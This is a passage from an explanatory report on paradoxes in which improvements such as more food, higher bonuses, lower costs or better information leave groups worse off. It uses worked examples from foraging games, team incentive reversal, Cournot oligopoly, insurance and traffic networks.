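Vacus and Korman found that raising *γ* can lower the equilibrium payoff only if a producer's payoff depends on what the others do. This holds for all producer–scrounger games in which adding producers never lowers anyone's payoff and raising *γ* never lowers a payoff when strategies stay fixed.

If it does not, producing pays a fixed amount at each value of *γ*, and no equilibrium can pay less, since any animal could switch to producing. If some members produce at the old equilibrium, everyone there gets the producer's payoff. That payoff does not fall when *γ* rises, so everyone gets at least as much at the new equilibrium. If nobody produced at the old equilibrium, the group had no producers to lose, and its members again do at least as well as before. Commuters are protected in the same way when they can take the train that always takes 45 minutes.

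The condition is necessary but not sufficient. When abundance multiplies both kinds of find, a producer's payoff still depends on how many others scrounge, but no reversal occurs.

The effect disappears from the foraging game if each producer eats only its finder's share and moves on, leaving the rest to the scroungers. A producer then gets *s*(1 + *γ*) whatever the others do. With two animals and a share of one half, each eats (1 + *γ*)/2 while *γ* is below 1 and *γ* after that, so the payoff never falls as *γ* rises. But the new rule leaves the animals worse off below the old threshold and no better off above it. When *γ* is 2, for example, each eats 2 units instead of 3, because both now scrounge at any *γ* above 1.

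In the company, the equivalent change is paying each worker only for their own product. Greater ability can then never lower a worker's payoff, but it can still lower output, so the employer is not protected. In the example with a cost of 5, a worker paid this way stops working hard at an ability of about 2.2, where the pay lost equals the effort saved, and output suddenly halves.

### How well the games fit animals and firms

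The theory of animal behaviour gives good support to one part of the foraging game. In *Producing and scrounging can have stabilizing effects at multiple levels of organization*, Vickery (2020) points out that a group with more scroungers finds less food, because scroungers do not search. He adds that scrounging increases with group size, so the food per animal falls as a group grows. But that loss comes from crowding, and the foraging game depends on scrounging increasing with the food supply.

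The evidence on that point is mixed. Animals scrounge more when food lies in a few rich patches, and less when the finder's share is larger, according to *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others’ efforts on free riding* (Dubois and Richard-Dionne, 2020). If a good year makes each patch richer, a finder probably eats a smaller fraction before others arrive, and the temptation to scrounge should grow faster than in the game. However, *Two predators, one prey model that integrates the effect of supplementary food* (2024) describes stealing food as more important when food is scarce or hunting takes a lot of energy, though much of that work concerns theft between species rather than joining a flockmate at a patch.

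The game also lets every scrounger eat from every find. In Dubois and Richard-Dionne's model, scroungers spread out over the patches available at the time, which seems closer to what a bird can do. When several producers find food at once, a scrounger that can visit only one of them misses the rest. So in a year with more patches, scrounging might be less tempting than the game predicts.

Another assumption is that animals change tactics freely, so if both tactics are in use at equilibrium, they must bring equal returns. Cram and colleagues (2023) studied honeyguides, African birds that lead people to bees' nests and eat the wax, and found that producing brought higher returns than scrounging. Many birds switched between the two, yet some seemed predisposed to one tactic. Aplin and Morand-Ferron likewise report that individuals tend to differ consistently in how much they scrounge. A group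 with such fixed habits would respond less to a change in the food supply, which could help or hurt the group.

Over longer periods, *γ* would change, because the food supply depends on how much the animals eat. In some models of predators and prey, more food for the prey makes both populations swing so widely that they risk collapse, which ecologists call the paradox of enrichment. *Scrounging by foragers can resolve the paradox of enrichment* (Toyokawa, 2017) showed that scrounging can prevent this if it is common enough among the predators. Eating less today may therefore help a population survive, a benefit that the foraging game leaves out.

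For firms, the doubtful assumption is that satisfaction has an upper limit. Vacus and Korman cite a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that high income does not improve emotional well-being, though it does improve how people rate their lives. Matthew Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers later found that happiness rises with the logarithm of income up to $100,000 a year, and flattens after that only among less happy people. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that such data do not establish how a rise in income would affect any given person.

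The difference matters because a logarithm has no upper limit. If satisfaction grew with the logarithm of salary and every worker always completed a product, doubling everyone's ability would add the same amount to every payoff in the game. Nobody would have a reason to work less, so the reversal would not occur. Surveys of happiness are also an uncertain guide to effort, because people may well work for money that does not make them happier.

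Caps on pay itself are easier to find. A very able employee may reach the top grade of a salary scale or the maximum bonus without trying, much as in the simulation with four workers. The company game is most plausible in firms with such caps, provided that each person's pay also depends on colleagues' work.

*Credit Attribution and Collaborative Work* (Ozerturk and Yildirim, 2019) models teams in which the public gives each member credit according to how much effort it thinks they made. Projects count as easy or difficult depending on how the cost of extra effort rises. On easy projects, abler collaborators work less and receive less credit and a lower payoff. On difficult projects, the opposite is true.

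## Higher rewards that reduce effort in teams

In the company game, abler workers put in less effort because a larger salary adds little to their satisfaction. Higher rewards can also reduce a team's effort even if its members value extra money just as much as they earn more. *Incentive Reversal* (Winter, 2009) gives that name to situations in which a higher reward for everyone leads fewer people to work, although all of them are fully rational.

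### Two colleagues and a bid

Suppose two colleagues prepare a bid for a contract, one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Each can work hard, at a cost of 1, or shirk. The bid never wins if both shirk. It wins with probability 0.1 if only the first works, 0.3 if only the second works, and 0.55 if both do. The employer sees only whether the bid wins, so she pays each a bonus if it does and nothing otherwise. On Tuesday, though, the second colleague can see whether the first worked hard.

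Suppose the bonus is 3. If the first colleague worked, the second can raise the chance of winning by 0.45, which is worth 1.35 to her, so she works. If he shirked, she can raise it by only 0.3, which is worth 0.9, so she shirks too. He knows she will copy him. If he works, he gets 0.55 × 3 − 1 = 0.65, and if he shirks he gets nothing. So both work, and she also gets 0.65.

Now the employer raises the bonus to 3.6. Working alone is worth 1.08 to the second colleague, so she works whatever the first colleague did on Monday. He would get 0.55 × 3.6 − 1 = 0.98 by working, but 0.3 × 3.6 = 1.08 by shirking. He shirks, so the chance of winning falls from 0.55 to 0.3 and she ends up with 0.08.

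If both had kept working, the raise would have given each of them 0.33 more. By stopping, he gains another 0.10 and reduces her payoff by 0.90. Their total falls from 1.30 to 1.16, so the raise leaves the pair worse off, though he is better off. The employer loses as well. If she was willing to pay two bonuses of 3 for a contract, it must be worth more than 6 to her, and at any such value she loses more from the lost contracts than she saves on bonuses.

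When she is working anyway, his effort adds 0.25 to the chance of winning. That is worth 0.75 to him at a bonus of 3 and 0.9 at 3.6, both less than his effort cost of 1. He worked at the lower bonus only because she would have stopped if he had stopped. This was an implicit threat, although she never had to say or intend anything. The raise removed the threat because she would now lose more by stopping than she would save in effort.

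| Bonus for each | What the second colleague does | Who works | Chance of winning | First's payoff | Second's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always shirks | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Copies the first | Both | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 3.6 | Always works | Second only | 0.30 | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| 4.4 | Always works | Both | 0.55 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

The harmful range runs from a bonus of 3.33, where the second colleague starts to work whatever the first does, to a bonus of 4, where the first colleague's own contribution becomes worth the effort. A raise from below this range to above it does no harm. A raise for the first colleague alone does no harm either, because the second would still copy him.

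An employer who knew all these numbers would avoid this problem, since bonuses of 1.9 for the first colleague and 2.3 for the second are enough to make both work. The problem can arise when employers have to guess them, or when a team's rewards rise for unplanned reasons, such as a general pay increase or a tool that makes the work easier.

If the second colleague could not see what the first had done, nobody would work at a bonus of 3 and only she would work at 3.6, so the raise would increase effort. Incentive reversal in this example therefore requires one person to act after watching another, whereas in the company game both workers choose at once.

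### Who loses

In Winter's 2024 lecture slides, also titled *Incentive Reversal*, the project succeeds for certain if both people work, with probability 0.9 if one does and 0.81 if neither does. Effort again costs 1. With rewards of 5.5 for the first person and 11 for the second, both work. If both rewards rise by 15 percent, the first person stops working, because the second now works whether or not the first does.

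Both workers gain in this example. The first worker's payoff rises from 4.5 to 5.7 and the second's from 10 to about 10.4. Only the employer loses, paying about 17.1 in expected rewards instead of 16.5 for a project that now fails one time in ten. Winter defines incentive reversal by the number of people who work, so it can occur without making the workers worse off.

With two workers, a raise can never leave both worse off. The one who stops working could have continued after the raise, and the other would still have worked too, so he would have been better off than before. He stops only because he is even better off shirking. The other worker may gain or lose, depending on whether her raise makes up for his lost effort.

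### Which teams are vulnerable

The theorem for two workers is that incentive reversal is possible, at some pair of reward levels, if and only if their tasks are complementary, meaning that one person's effort raises the chance of success more when the other works than when the other shirks. In the bid, the first colleague's effort adds 0.25 to the chance of success if the second works and 0.1 if she doesn't.

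Higher rewards can reduce effort only if the workers' efforts are complementary, meaning that one worker's effort achieves more when the other also works. If the second worker works after seeing the first work, a higher reward cannot make her stop. The first worker must therefore be the one who stops, and he stops only because his choice no longer affects hers. At the lower reward she must have been copying him, working if he worked and shirking if he shirked. One reward can produce both responses only if her effort achieves more when he works.

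Complementary tasks are also sufficient for a raise to reduce effort. Some rewards then lead her to work exactly when he does, and a large enough raise leads her to work whatever he does. An employer can always find a reward for him that makes working worthwhile if she works only when he does, but not if she works anyway. In the bid, any bonus for him between 1.82 and 4 has this effect.

For larger teams of identical workers, Winter proved that a team is immune exactly when it has decreasing returns, meaning that each further worker adds less to the chance of success than the one before. Suppose a team of three succeeds with probability 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9 when zero, one, two or three of them work. The second worker adds 0.2, less than the first, but the third adds 0.3, so some raise would reduce the number who work. If each further worker adds more than the one before, higher rewards can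 reduce the number who work from the whole team to one person.

When workers' efforts are complementary, employers also have the best reasons to pay them jointly. In *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of theories of pay, Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) explain that collective rewards make each worker take account of how his effort helps the others. When nobody can measure individual output, as with movers carrying furniture, employers can use only collective rewards, and free riding becomes pervasive. So a team bonus often makes sense for the teams most susceptible to incentive reversal.

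The reward can be something other than money. Winter describes a fund-raiser who approaches donors one after another for a cause that needs a certain sum to go ahead. If he makes the cause so attractive that the last donors would give whatever the others do, the early donors may not give.

### Experiments with student teams

*Can Higher Rewards Lead to Less Effort?* (Klor, Kube, Winter and colleagues, 2014) reported two experiments that supported the theory. Jalali, Nasrollahi and Hatefi Madjumerd repeated the work with students in Iran, using the earlier study's parameters for their first experiment (*An Experimental Study of Incentive Reversal in Sequential and Simultaneous Games*, 2019).

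In that experiment, 182 students each played 12 games in pairs, making 2,184 decisions in all. There were three sets of payoffs, each with low and high rewards, and in half the games the second player saw the first player's choice before deciding. In one set, a team produced 50 units if neither member worked, 70 if one did and 100 if both did, and working cost a player 1,000 points. The low rewards per unit were 28 points for the first player and 43 for the second, and the high rewards were 31 and 60. When the second player can see the first player's choice, theory predicts that both work at the low rewards and only the second works at the high ones.

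First players did work less when rewards rose. In the games with visible choices, 54 percent of them worked at the low rewards and fewer than half at the high ones. But the teams' total output hardly changed. The table gives average output over the three sets of payoffs.

| | Predicted, low rewards | Predicted, high rewards | Observed, low rewards | Observed, high rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player sees the first's choice | 100 | 70 | 75.3 | 75.6 |
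| Both choose at once | 50 | 70 | 74.4 | 77.9 |

In the games with visible choices, the number of teams in which both members worked fell from 95 to 81 out of 273, but the number in which neither worked also fell, from 68 to 35. The employer paid 28 percent more for the same output. According to Jalali and colleagues, Klor and colleagues had also found a fall in team output, and only in the games with visible choices, as the theory predicts.

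The theory relies on the threat that second players will shirk if the first player does, but this threat was weak among the Iranian students. At the low rewards, the theory predicts that second players will always copy the first. Instead, 63 percent worked after the first player had worked, and 45 percent worked after the first player had shirked. If second players had reacted like this in every game, first players would have earned more by shirking in all three sets of payoffs, even before the raise.

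First players also worked less after the raise when both players chose at once, and only 41 percent of them worked at the high rewards. Loss of the threat can't explain this, because there was no threat in these games. First players may have resented getting the smaller raise. The second player got the larger raise in all three sets, and in the one described above the first player got 3 more points per unit while the second got 17 more. If first players did resent this, resentment may also explain part of the drop in their effort in the visible games.

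### Cheaper effort in teams of three

In the second experiment, the improvement was a lower cost of effort. Each team of three started with 30 Israeli shekels, about 8 dollars, and each member who worked doubled the total. The three then split it equally, and those who had worked paid their own costs. Members decided in turn whether to work, which initially cost the first 60 shekels, the second 55 and the third 25.

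At these costs the third player works only if both of the others have, since this raises her share from 40 to 80 shekels. If only one has, working would raise her share from 20 to 40, which is less than her cost of 25. The second player therefore works if the first has, because the third will follow, and the first works because both others will then work. Their payoffs are 20, 25 and 55. If the costs fall to 55, 50 and 5, the third player works even if nobody else has, so the other two don't, and the payoffs become 20, 20 and 15. Nobody gains and two players lose, which makes this a cleaner reversal than any in the two-player games. The total payoff falls from 100 to 55.

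Jalali and colleagues collected 420 observations from 210 students, though their table of decisions lists only 133 people at each cost level. Students wrote down in advance what they would do after each possible choice by the players before them.

| | High costs | Low costs |
|---|---|---|
| First player works | 33% | 21% |
| Second player works after the first has | 40% | 20% |
| Third player works after both others shirked | 22% | 90% |
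| Average team output, in shekels | 83 | 82 |
| Predicted team output | 240 | 60 |

The changes go in the predicted direction, and the third players behave much as expected. But at high costs, two thirds of the first players shirked, while the theory predicts that all of them will work. Given what the later players chose, shirking was the better choice, since a first player could expect to gain about 16 shekels by shirking and lose about 9 by working. The equilibrium in which all three work requires each player to trust the next one to follow, but too few players did.

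When the cost of effort fell, the average number of people working rose from 1.04 to 1.3 per team, whereas the theory predicts a fall from three to one. Output stayed the same because high-cost teams more often had either all three members working or none, and a team in which all three work produces eight times as much as one in which nobody does. *Reversal Incentives, Game Theory, Team Product, Experimental Study* reports results closer to the theory from another experiment, with 135 students in Iran in teams of three, in which higher costs of effort led to more effort and more output.

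Across the experiments, people who move early do less when those after them have stronger reasons to work. Whether the team as a whole does worse is much less certain.

Spite or a sense of fairness may protect the team from this effect. In the bid with a bonus of 3.6, if the second colleague refuses to work after the first has shirked, she loses only 0.08 and he loses 1.08. He is therefore better off working if he thinks the chance that she will refuse is more than about 9 percent. Among the Iranian pairs, second players refused in 21 percent of such cases at the high rewards, although it cost them money. Gächter and colleagues (2009) found similar behaviour when two people paid in turn towards a good that both would enjoy. Second movers were willing to punish a first mover who had free ridden, but unwilling to reward one who had contributed.

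People may also fail to think ahead. The first colleague shirks only if he works out how the raise will change what his partner does on Tuesday. Otherwise, he may simply see a bigger bonus and try harder.

### Why this is not crowding out

Psychologists have a different explanation for rewards that backfire. Since Edward Deci's work in 1971, they have argued that payment can crowd out the enjoyment of a task. People start doing for money what they used to do because they liked it, and if the money is too little to make up for the lost enjoyment, they do it less well. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* calls this the default model of incentives in psychology, though not everyone accepts it.

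Crowding out can happen to someone who works alone, because the payment changes how that person feels about the task. Such a payment may not be an improvement in this report's terms, since it can make a person worse off even with everyone's choices held fixed. Incentive reversal doesn't require anyone's feelings to change. The second colleague responds to her raise as an employer would hope, and the first stops working because of her raise, not his own.

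The evidence on crowding out is mixed too. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a review of 40 years of studies, found that enjoyment better predicted the quality of work, while incentives better predicted its quantity. It concluded that enjoyment and incentives need not conflict. Irsova and colleagues also combined many studies and found that payment had only a weak effect on performance, even in the laboratory. A weak average effect could hide many cases of crowding out, or it could mean that most people in experiments already try about as hard as they can.

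The two explanations predict different things when an employer takes the reward away. In the bid, cutting the bonus back to 3 restores the threat, and the first colleague goes back to work, but lost goodwill may not return so easily. In eight experiments on voluntary cooperation between employers and workers, *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) found that incentive contracts could still depress cooperation after the experimenters abolished them.

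## Lower costs that reduce every firm's profit

Lower costs can hurt competing firms because they all respond by producing more. The extra output pushes the price down, sometimes so far that every firm earns less than it did before costs fell. Their customers gain from the lower price.

### Four firms and a cheaper process

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the standard model of this kind of competition in 1838. In his model, a few firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make without knowing what the others will do. The price falls as their total output grows. A firm that sells more therefore lowers the price for its rivals too, much as a driver on a narrow road delays everyone else.

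Suppose four firms sell a product that costs 2 per tonne to make and sells for 1/*Q*² per tonne, where *Q* is their total output in millions of tonnes. In equilibrium, the firms together produce half a million tonnes, the price is 4 and each firm earns a profit of 0.25 million. If a firm made an extra tonne, it would sell for almost 4 but would reduce the firm's revenue from its other sales by 2, so it would add only 2 to revenue, which is what it costs to make.

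A new process then cuts the cost of a tonne to 0.5. If nobody changed their output, each firm's profit would rise to about 0.44 million. But an extra tonne now raises the profit of the firm that makes it by 1.5 and reduces the revenue of each of the other three firms by 2. All four expand until they produce a million tonnes between them and the price falls to 1. Each firm then earns 0.125 million, half its profit before the new process.

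For any cost *c*, the equilibrium price in this example is 2*c* and the four firms' total profit is √(*c*/2). To sell twice as much, the firms must cut the price to a quarter, so buyers spend half as much in total.

No firm would refuse the new process, as the profits at each stage of its spread make clear:

| Firms using the new process | Price | Profit of each firm using it (millions) | Profit of each other firm (millions) |
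|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | – | 0.250 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 0.645 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.506 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.272 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.125 | – |

A firm earns more with the process than without it, whatever the other firms do. The last firm to adopt it has already stopped producing, because the price has dropped below its old cost.

### Seade's condition

The economist Jesús Seade worked out when lower costs reduce every firm's profit. In *Profitable cost increases and the shifting of taxation*, Seade (1985) studied how cost increases, from a tax or a rise in input prices, affect firms' output and profits. He had already given the condition in an earlier version, *Prices, Profits and Taxes in Oligopoly* (Seade, 1983).

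Let *n* identical firms each produce *q* = *Q*/*n* at a constant cost of *c* per unit. Write *P* for the price, *P*′ for the slope of the price curve and *P*″ for the rate at which that slope changes. Each firm expands until an extra unit brings in exactly what it costs:

*P* + *QP*′/*n* = *c*

The result depends on how quickly the price curve flattens as output grows. *E* = −*QP*″/*P*′ measures this as the percentage by which the slope shrinks when output rises by 1 percent. *E* is 0 on a straight line and 3 in the example.

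If output changes by a small amount, the left side of the equation changes by *P*′(*n* + 1 − *E*)/*n* times that amount. The price therefore changes by *n*/(*n* + 1 − *E*) for each unit change in cost, a ratio economists call the pass-through.

A small cost increase then affects a firm's profit in two ways, both in proportion to its output *q*:

- The margin on each unit changes by the pass-through minus 1, which adds *q*(*E* − 1)/(*n* + 1 − *E*).
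- The firm sells fewer units and loses the margin on them, which takes away *q*/(*n* + 1 − *E*).

Adding the two gives a change in profit of *q*(*E* − 2)/(*n* + 1 − *E*) for each unit increase in cost. If *E* is between 2 and *n* + 1, this is positive, so lower costs reduce every firm's profit. The equilibrium is stable only if *E* is below the upper limit. Above it, a small departure from equilibrium would lead to ever larger adjustments.

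With a single firm, both limits are 2, so the range is empty. A monopolist never loses from an improvement, and neither does anyone else who decides alone.

The rule is simpler when demand has a constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 percent rise in price reduces sales by the same percentage whatever the starting price. The price is then a fixed multiple of cost, and profit is a fixed share of what buyers spend. A cost cut lowers profit exactly when it lowers total spending, which happens when the elasticity is below 1, as in the example, where it is ½.

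| Number of firms | Range of *E* for the reversal | Elasticity of demand, if constant | Pass-through must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 3 | ½ to 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | ⅓ to 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 to 6 | ⅕ to 1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2 to 11 | ⅒ to 1 | 1.11 |

Seade noticed that the range widens as the number of firms grows, and suggested that the effect "may be about as likely to occur as not". Steinberg and Zangwill used almost the same words about Braess's paradox in the same year. Seade's estimate depends on the assumption that constant elasticity describes real demand better than a straight line does. If demand is instead the straight line *P* = 10 − *Q*, the same cost cut with four firms raises each firm's profit from 2.56 to 3.61.

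Seade's 1983 paper also concluded that the condition holds for firms of unequal size, provided that every firm's unit cost changes by the same amount. A direct calculation contradicts this. At the stage in the first table where only one firm has the new process, that firm sells 42 percent of the output. If every firm's unit cost then falls by another 0.1, the large firm's profit rises from 0.645 to 0.659 million, while each small firm's profit falls from 0.133 to 0.124 million. With this demand curve and four firms, a small cost cut for everyone raises the profit of any firm with more than a third of the market.

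Seade suggested that the theory might apply to the seven dominant oil companies, though he did not analyse the industry in any detail. Their profits rose sharply after the price of crude oil jumped in 1973. Seade thought this could be explained without the increased collusion that popular accounts blamed, because drivers and households could not quickly cut their use of oil. The companies' profits fell again once consumers had had time to adjust.

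### The buyers' gain

In the example, the firms together lose 0.5 million when their costs fall. Buyers gain 2 million, counting the savings on what they already bought and the value of their extra purchases, so society gains 1.5 million. In Braess's network, by contrast, each driver's nine extra minutes on the road benefit nobody.

In this model, a cost cut for identical firms always increases the combined benefit to firms and buyers. The existing output becomes cheaper to make, and each extra unit is worth more to its buyer than it costs to make, because the price is above the cost. The cut can leave the group worse off only if the group consists of the firms alone.

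The loss can still matter for policy. Investors may put their money elsewhere when an industry becomes more efficient but less profitable. If the buyers live abroad, a government may even prefer higher costs. Seade observed that a tax on exporters who face inelastic world demand could raise both their profits and the government's revenue, at the expense of foreign customers.

The firms' loss may also shrink if some of them leave the market. Suppose each of the four also pays a fixed cost of 0.2 million. Each makes a profit of 0.05 million before the new process and loses 0.075 million afterwards. If one firm closes, the price settles at 1.5 and the other three earn 0.072 million each, more than they did at the start. Buyers lose part of their gain but still pay far less than the original price of 4.

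### Better conditions in one of two markets

A firm can also lose when a market it has to itself improves. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983, published in a journal in 1985), Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer explained how a firm's action in one market can change its rivals' behaviour in another. Harks and von Falkenhausen restate their example in *Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (2016).

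Firm A is the only seller in its home market, where it can sell any quantity at a price of 50. It also competes with firm B in a second market, where the price is 200 minus their total sales. Producing *q* units costs either firm *q*²/2, so the 50th unit costs about 50 and later ones cost more. In equilibrium, each firm sells 50 units in the shared market at a price of 100 and earns 3,750. Firm A sells nothing at home because another unit would cost more than the 50 it would sell for.

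The home price then rises to 55. A now sells 8 units at home and only 47 in the shared market, where B expands to 51. A's profit drops to 3,721.5, although it sells more in total and gets higher prices in both markets. B's profit rises to 3,901.5.

The higher home price has no direct effect on A's profit, because A was selling nothing there. If B had stayed at 50 units, A could have gained 18.75 by moving some sales to the home market. But each unit that A sells at home makes its next unit more expensive to produce, so A sells less in the shared market and B sells more. This strategic effect costs A 47.25, for a net loss of 28.5. A would do better if it could convince B that it would never sell at home.

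The two firms' total profit rises by 123, but customers in the shared market lose 198 because they pay 102 instead of 100. This improvement therefore leaves firms and customers together 75 worse off, whereas the cost cut for four identical firms did not make them worse off overall.

### How large the loss can be

A's loss is less than 1 percent of its profit. Harks and von Falkenhausen calculated the worst case for any number of markets and firms, assuming that the price in each market falls in a straight line as more is sold and that extra units never become cheaper to make. With *n* firms, a rise in prices can reduce a firm's profit by at most (*n* − 1)²/(4*n*²), which is 6.25 percent with two firms and approaches 25 percent with many. The firms' combined profit can also fall by at most 25 percent, and the total gain to firms and buyers by at most a sixth. They constructed examples that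 reach each limit or come arbitrarily close to it.

One such example has one efficient firm that can make one unit at no cost, and many rivals whose cost is 1 per unit. The price in the shared market is 2 minus total sales. At first the efficient firm sells its whole unit there at a price of 1, so its rivals can't profit by selling there. Then the price in its home market rises from 0 to ½, and it moves half of its unit there. Its rivals replace those sales in the shared market, which keeps the price there at about 1 instead of letting it rise. The efficient firm's profit falls from 1 to ¾, and its rivals earn almost nothing.

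Society also loses, because the rivals spend ½ to produce what the efficient firm could have supplied at no cost, while the half unit sold at home is worth only ¼. The total gain to firms and buyers falls from 1½ to 1¼, a loss of one sixth, which is the maximum.

Harks and von Falkenhausen found that large losses occur only when a firm's costs rise steeply and its rivals can expand cheaply. Losses can be much worse outside their assumptions. If the price falls increasingly fast as sales grow, price rises of 0.01 in one market and 0.03 in another can eliminate 98 percent of a firm's profit, given enough competitors. Fixed costs can also turn a modest loss into one that eliminates the firm's entire profit.

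The same limits apply in reverse when prices fall. A government could raise a firm's profit by up to a third by taxing its home sales, because the firm would then compete harder abroad.

### How often costs pass through so strongly

Nobody seems to have counted the industries that meet Seade's condition, but estimates of pass-through give some indication of how many do. With *n* identical Cournot firms, pass-through has to exceed *n*/(*n* − 1), so a pass-through slightly above 1 is enough only when there are many firms.

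Sangani (2024), in *Pass-Through in Levels and the Incidence of Commodity Shocks*, measured how much retail prices rise, in money rather than percentages, when a commodity becomes more expensive. Retail gasoline prices rose almost exactly one for one with wholesale prices in Perth (0.99), Canada (1.01) and South Korea (1.00), and slightly less in the United States (0.95). For six foods, the figure ranged from 0.69 for sugar to 0.97 for frozen orange juice. Most of these figures are statistically indistinguishable from 1.

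In Seade's model, a pass-through of exactly 1 means that *E* is 1 and lower costs raise profits slightly. The price falls by as much as the cost, so firms gain only by selling more at the same margin. Sangani also found no sign that rising commodity costs raise operating profits or attract new firms. This is evidence against the assumption of constant elasticity, under which sellers of gasoline and basic foods should profit from rising costs because demand for these goods is inelastic.

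Other estimates are lower still. Mario Jametti found that sellers in ten Canadian cities passed on only part of gasoline taxes. In *Pumps and Plates*, Nguyen and Thevenot (2026) examined gasoline, diesel, wheat and rice in many countries and found incomplete pass-through on average, though many governments control these prices. They also found that retailers pass on increases more readily than decreases, so a cost cut is less likely to hurt them.

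Cement is the main exception. Miller, Osborne and Sheu (2017), in *Pass-through in a concentrated industry*, used 30 years of data and found that producers passed on more than 100% of changes in fuel costs. But cement is expensive to transport, so few firms compete in any one place, and with three firms the pass-through would have to exceed 1.5 for lower costs to reduce every firm's profit. This threshold is also less reliable for firms that sell several products. According to *Demand Curvature and Pass-Through in Multiproduct Oligopoly* (2026), a change in who owns which products can alter the pass-through even when demand stays the same. The estimates suggest that the condition is uncommon in everyday goods but possible in a few concentrated industries.

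In late April 2006, the price of a permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide in the European Union fell from 28 to 14 euros within days. Bushnell, Chong and Mansur (2013), in *Profiting from Regulation*, studied the daily returns of 552 stocks and found that share prices fell in the industries that emitted the most carbon or used the most electricity, suggesting that investors expected the lower costs to reduce profits. The falls were largest for firms that sold mainly within the EU, where their competitors' costs had fallen too.

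Bushnell and colleagues reported that electricity prices for future delivery dropped by about 10 percent. Among power companies, those with mostly nuclear or hydroelectric plants lost the most value. Because they needed few permits, the change lowered their competitors' costs without saving them much. Some coal-heavy companies also lost value, though less, despite the fall in their own costs.

However, governments had given firms most of their permits for free, and these lost half their value. A firm with enough free permits to cover its emissions saves nothing overall when permits become cheaper, but still gets a lower price for its product. Its profit can therefore fall even if the demand curve is a straight line.

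## Better information and more accurate algorithms

Cheaper production can hurt firms because their rivals respond to the same cost cut, and new information can hurt a group in a similar way. Someone who decides alone can't be made worse off by reliable information or by an extra option. In a group, the others also learn the information and change what they do, which may end an agreement that suited everyone.

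### News that arrives before the insurance

Suppose one farmer owns a hill farm and another owns a valley farm. In a wet year, the hill farm yields 9 tonnes of grain and the valley farm 1 tonne, and in a dry year the yields are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If neither farmer knows which is coming, they can agree in spring to pool their harvests, and each gets 5 tonnes for certain.

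Now suppose a perfectly reliable forecast comes out before they sign. The farmer who expects 9 tonnes has no reason to share them, so there is no agreement. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore has an even chance of ending up with 9 tonnes or 1. The average is still 5, but a bad year lowers his satisfaction more than a good year raises it. If his satisfaction is the square root of his harvest, it averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as he would get from a certain 4 tonnes. Each farmer would therefore give as much as a tonne to delay the forecast until they had signed. After the forecast, the farmer who expects 9 tonnes is glad to have it.

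Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that in a market where people trade claims to next year's corn, better information can leave the group worse off. If the traders dislike risk, they would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until trading was over. Economists call this harm the Hirshleifer effect. It does not occur if the news arrives after people have insured themselves.

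Most of the paper is about a different problem, that people spend too much on finding things out. In its main example, everyone will have 200 units of corn next year if the weather is good and 80 if it is bad. Because they are all alike, they have no reason to trade, and a public forecast changes prices but not what anyone eats. A person who alone knows that the weather will be good can raise his own consumption next year from 200 units to 333 by selling his claims to bad-weather corn, which only he knows to be worthless. His gain comes entirely from the others. Each person would pay for such a private forecast, as each neighbour at the well would pay for a pump, although the group gains nothing from it.

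Hirshleifer added that public news becomes useful when people can act on it. A farmer who knows the year will be dry can plant a drought-tolerant crop. In the example of the two farms, an early forecast is worth having if it lets each farmer add more than 0.8 tonnes to his harvest, whatever the weather. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects in an economy without insurance contracts. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder to trade risks with others. Where trading works better than preparing, even free and precise information is undesirable.

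A public forecast can also do harm when there is no insurance to lose. Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, studied people who want to make correct decisions but also to match the decisions of those they work with. Suppose Bob and Carol each put 95 percent of the weight on matching the other, Ann puts 20 percent on matching Bob, and all three put the rest on being right. Each has some private information, and then an authority publishes a forecast whose errors are typically three times as large as those in the private information.

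By Murayama's formulas, Bob and Carol base 69 percent of their decisions on this poor forecast because it is the only information they both see. They match each other better but are wrong more often, and Ann has to choose between being right and matching Bob. Her average loss, measured in squared errors, rises from 1.20 to 1.37, while Bob's and Carol's fall from 1.95 to 0.40. The group still gains if only one person is in Ann's position, but its total loss rises if there are 18 or more, all trying to match Bob. None of this can happen if everyone cares equally about matching others, however strongly.

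### Drivers who learn of more roads

A navigation app can slow down its own users by showing them routes they did not know, as Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Informational Braess' Paradox*. In their model, groups of drivers know different roads, and each driver takes the fastest route using only roads he knows. The informational paradox occurs when one group learns of more roads and its own travel time rises.

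In one of their examples, drivers can take a direct road or a route in two halves, each with a choice of two roads. The newcomers, with 3¼ units of traffic, know roads B and C and the direct road. The locals, with 1 unit, know A, D and the direct road. At first every trip takes 2½ units of time. Then the newcomers learn about A.

| Road | Travel time with *x* units of traffic | Traffic before | Traffic after |
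|---|---|---|---|
| A, first half | *x*/2 | 1 | 1½ |
| B, first half | ¾ + *x* | ¾ | 0 |
| C, second half | 4*x*/3 | ¾ | 1½ |
| D, second half | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct road | *x* | 2½ | 2¾ |

A newcomer who takes A and then C at first needs only 1½. Others follow, and both roads fill up. The locals, who had been taking A and then D, find A too slow and switch to the direct road, which slows down as well. When the traffic settles, every driver in both groups needs 2¾, which is 10 percent more than before.

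The roads form a series-parallel network, where the ordinary paradox is impossible. The new pattern would also be the equilibrium if everybody knew every road. The drivers' ignorance had helped by keeping them off some roads, as closures would.

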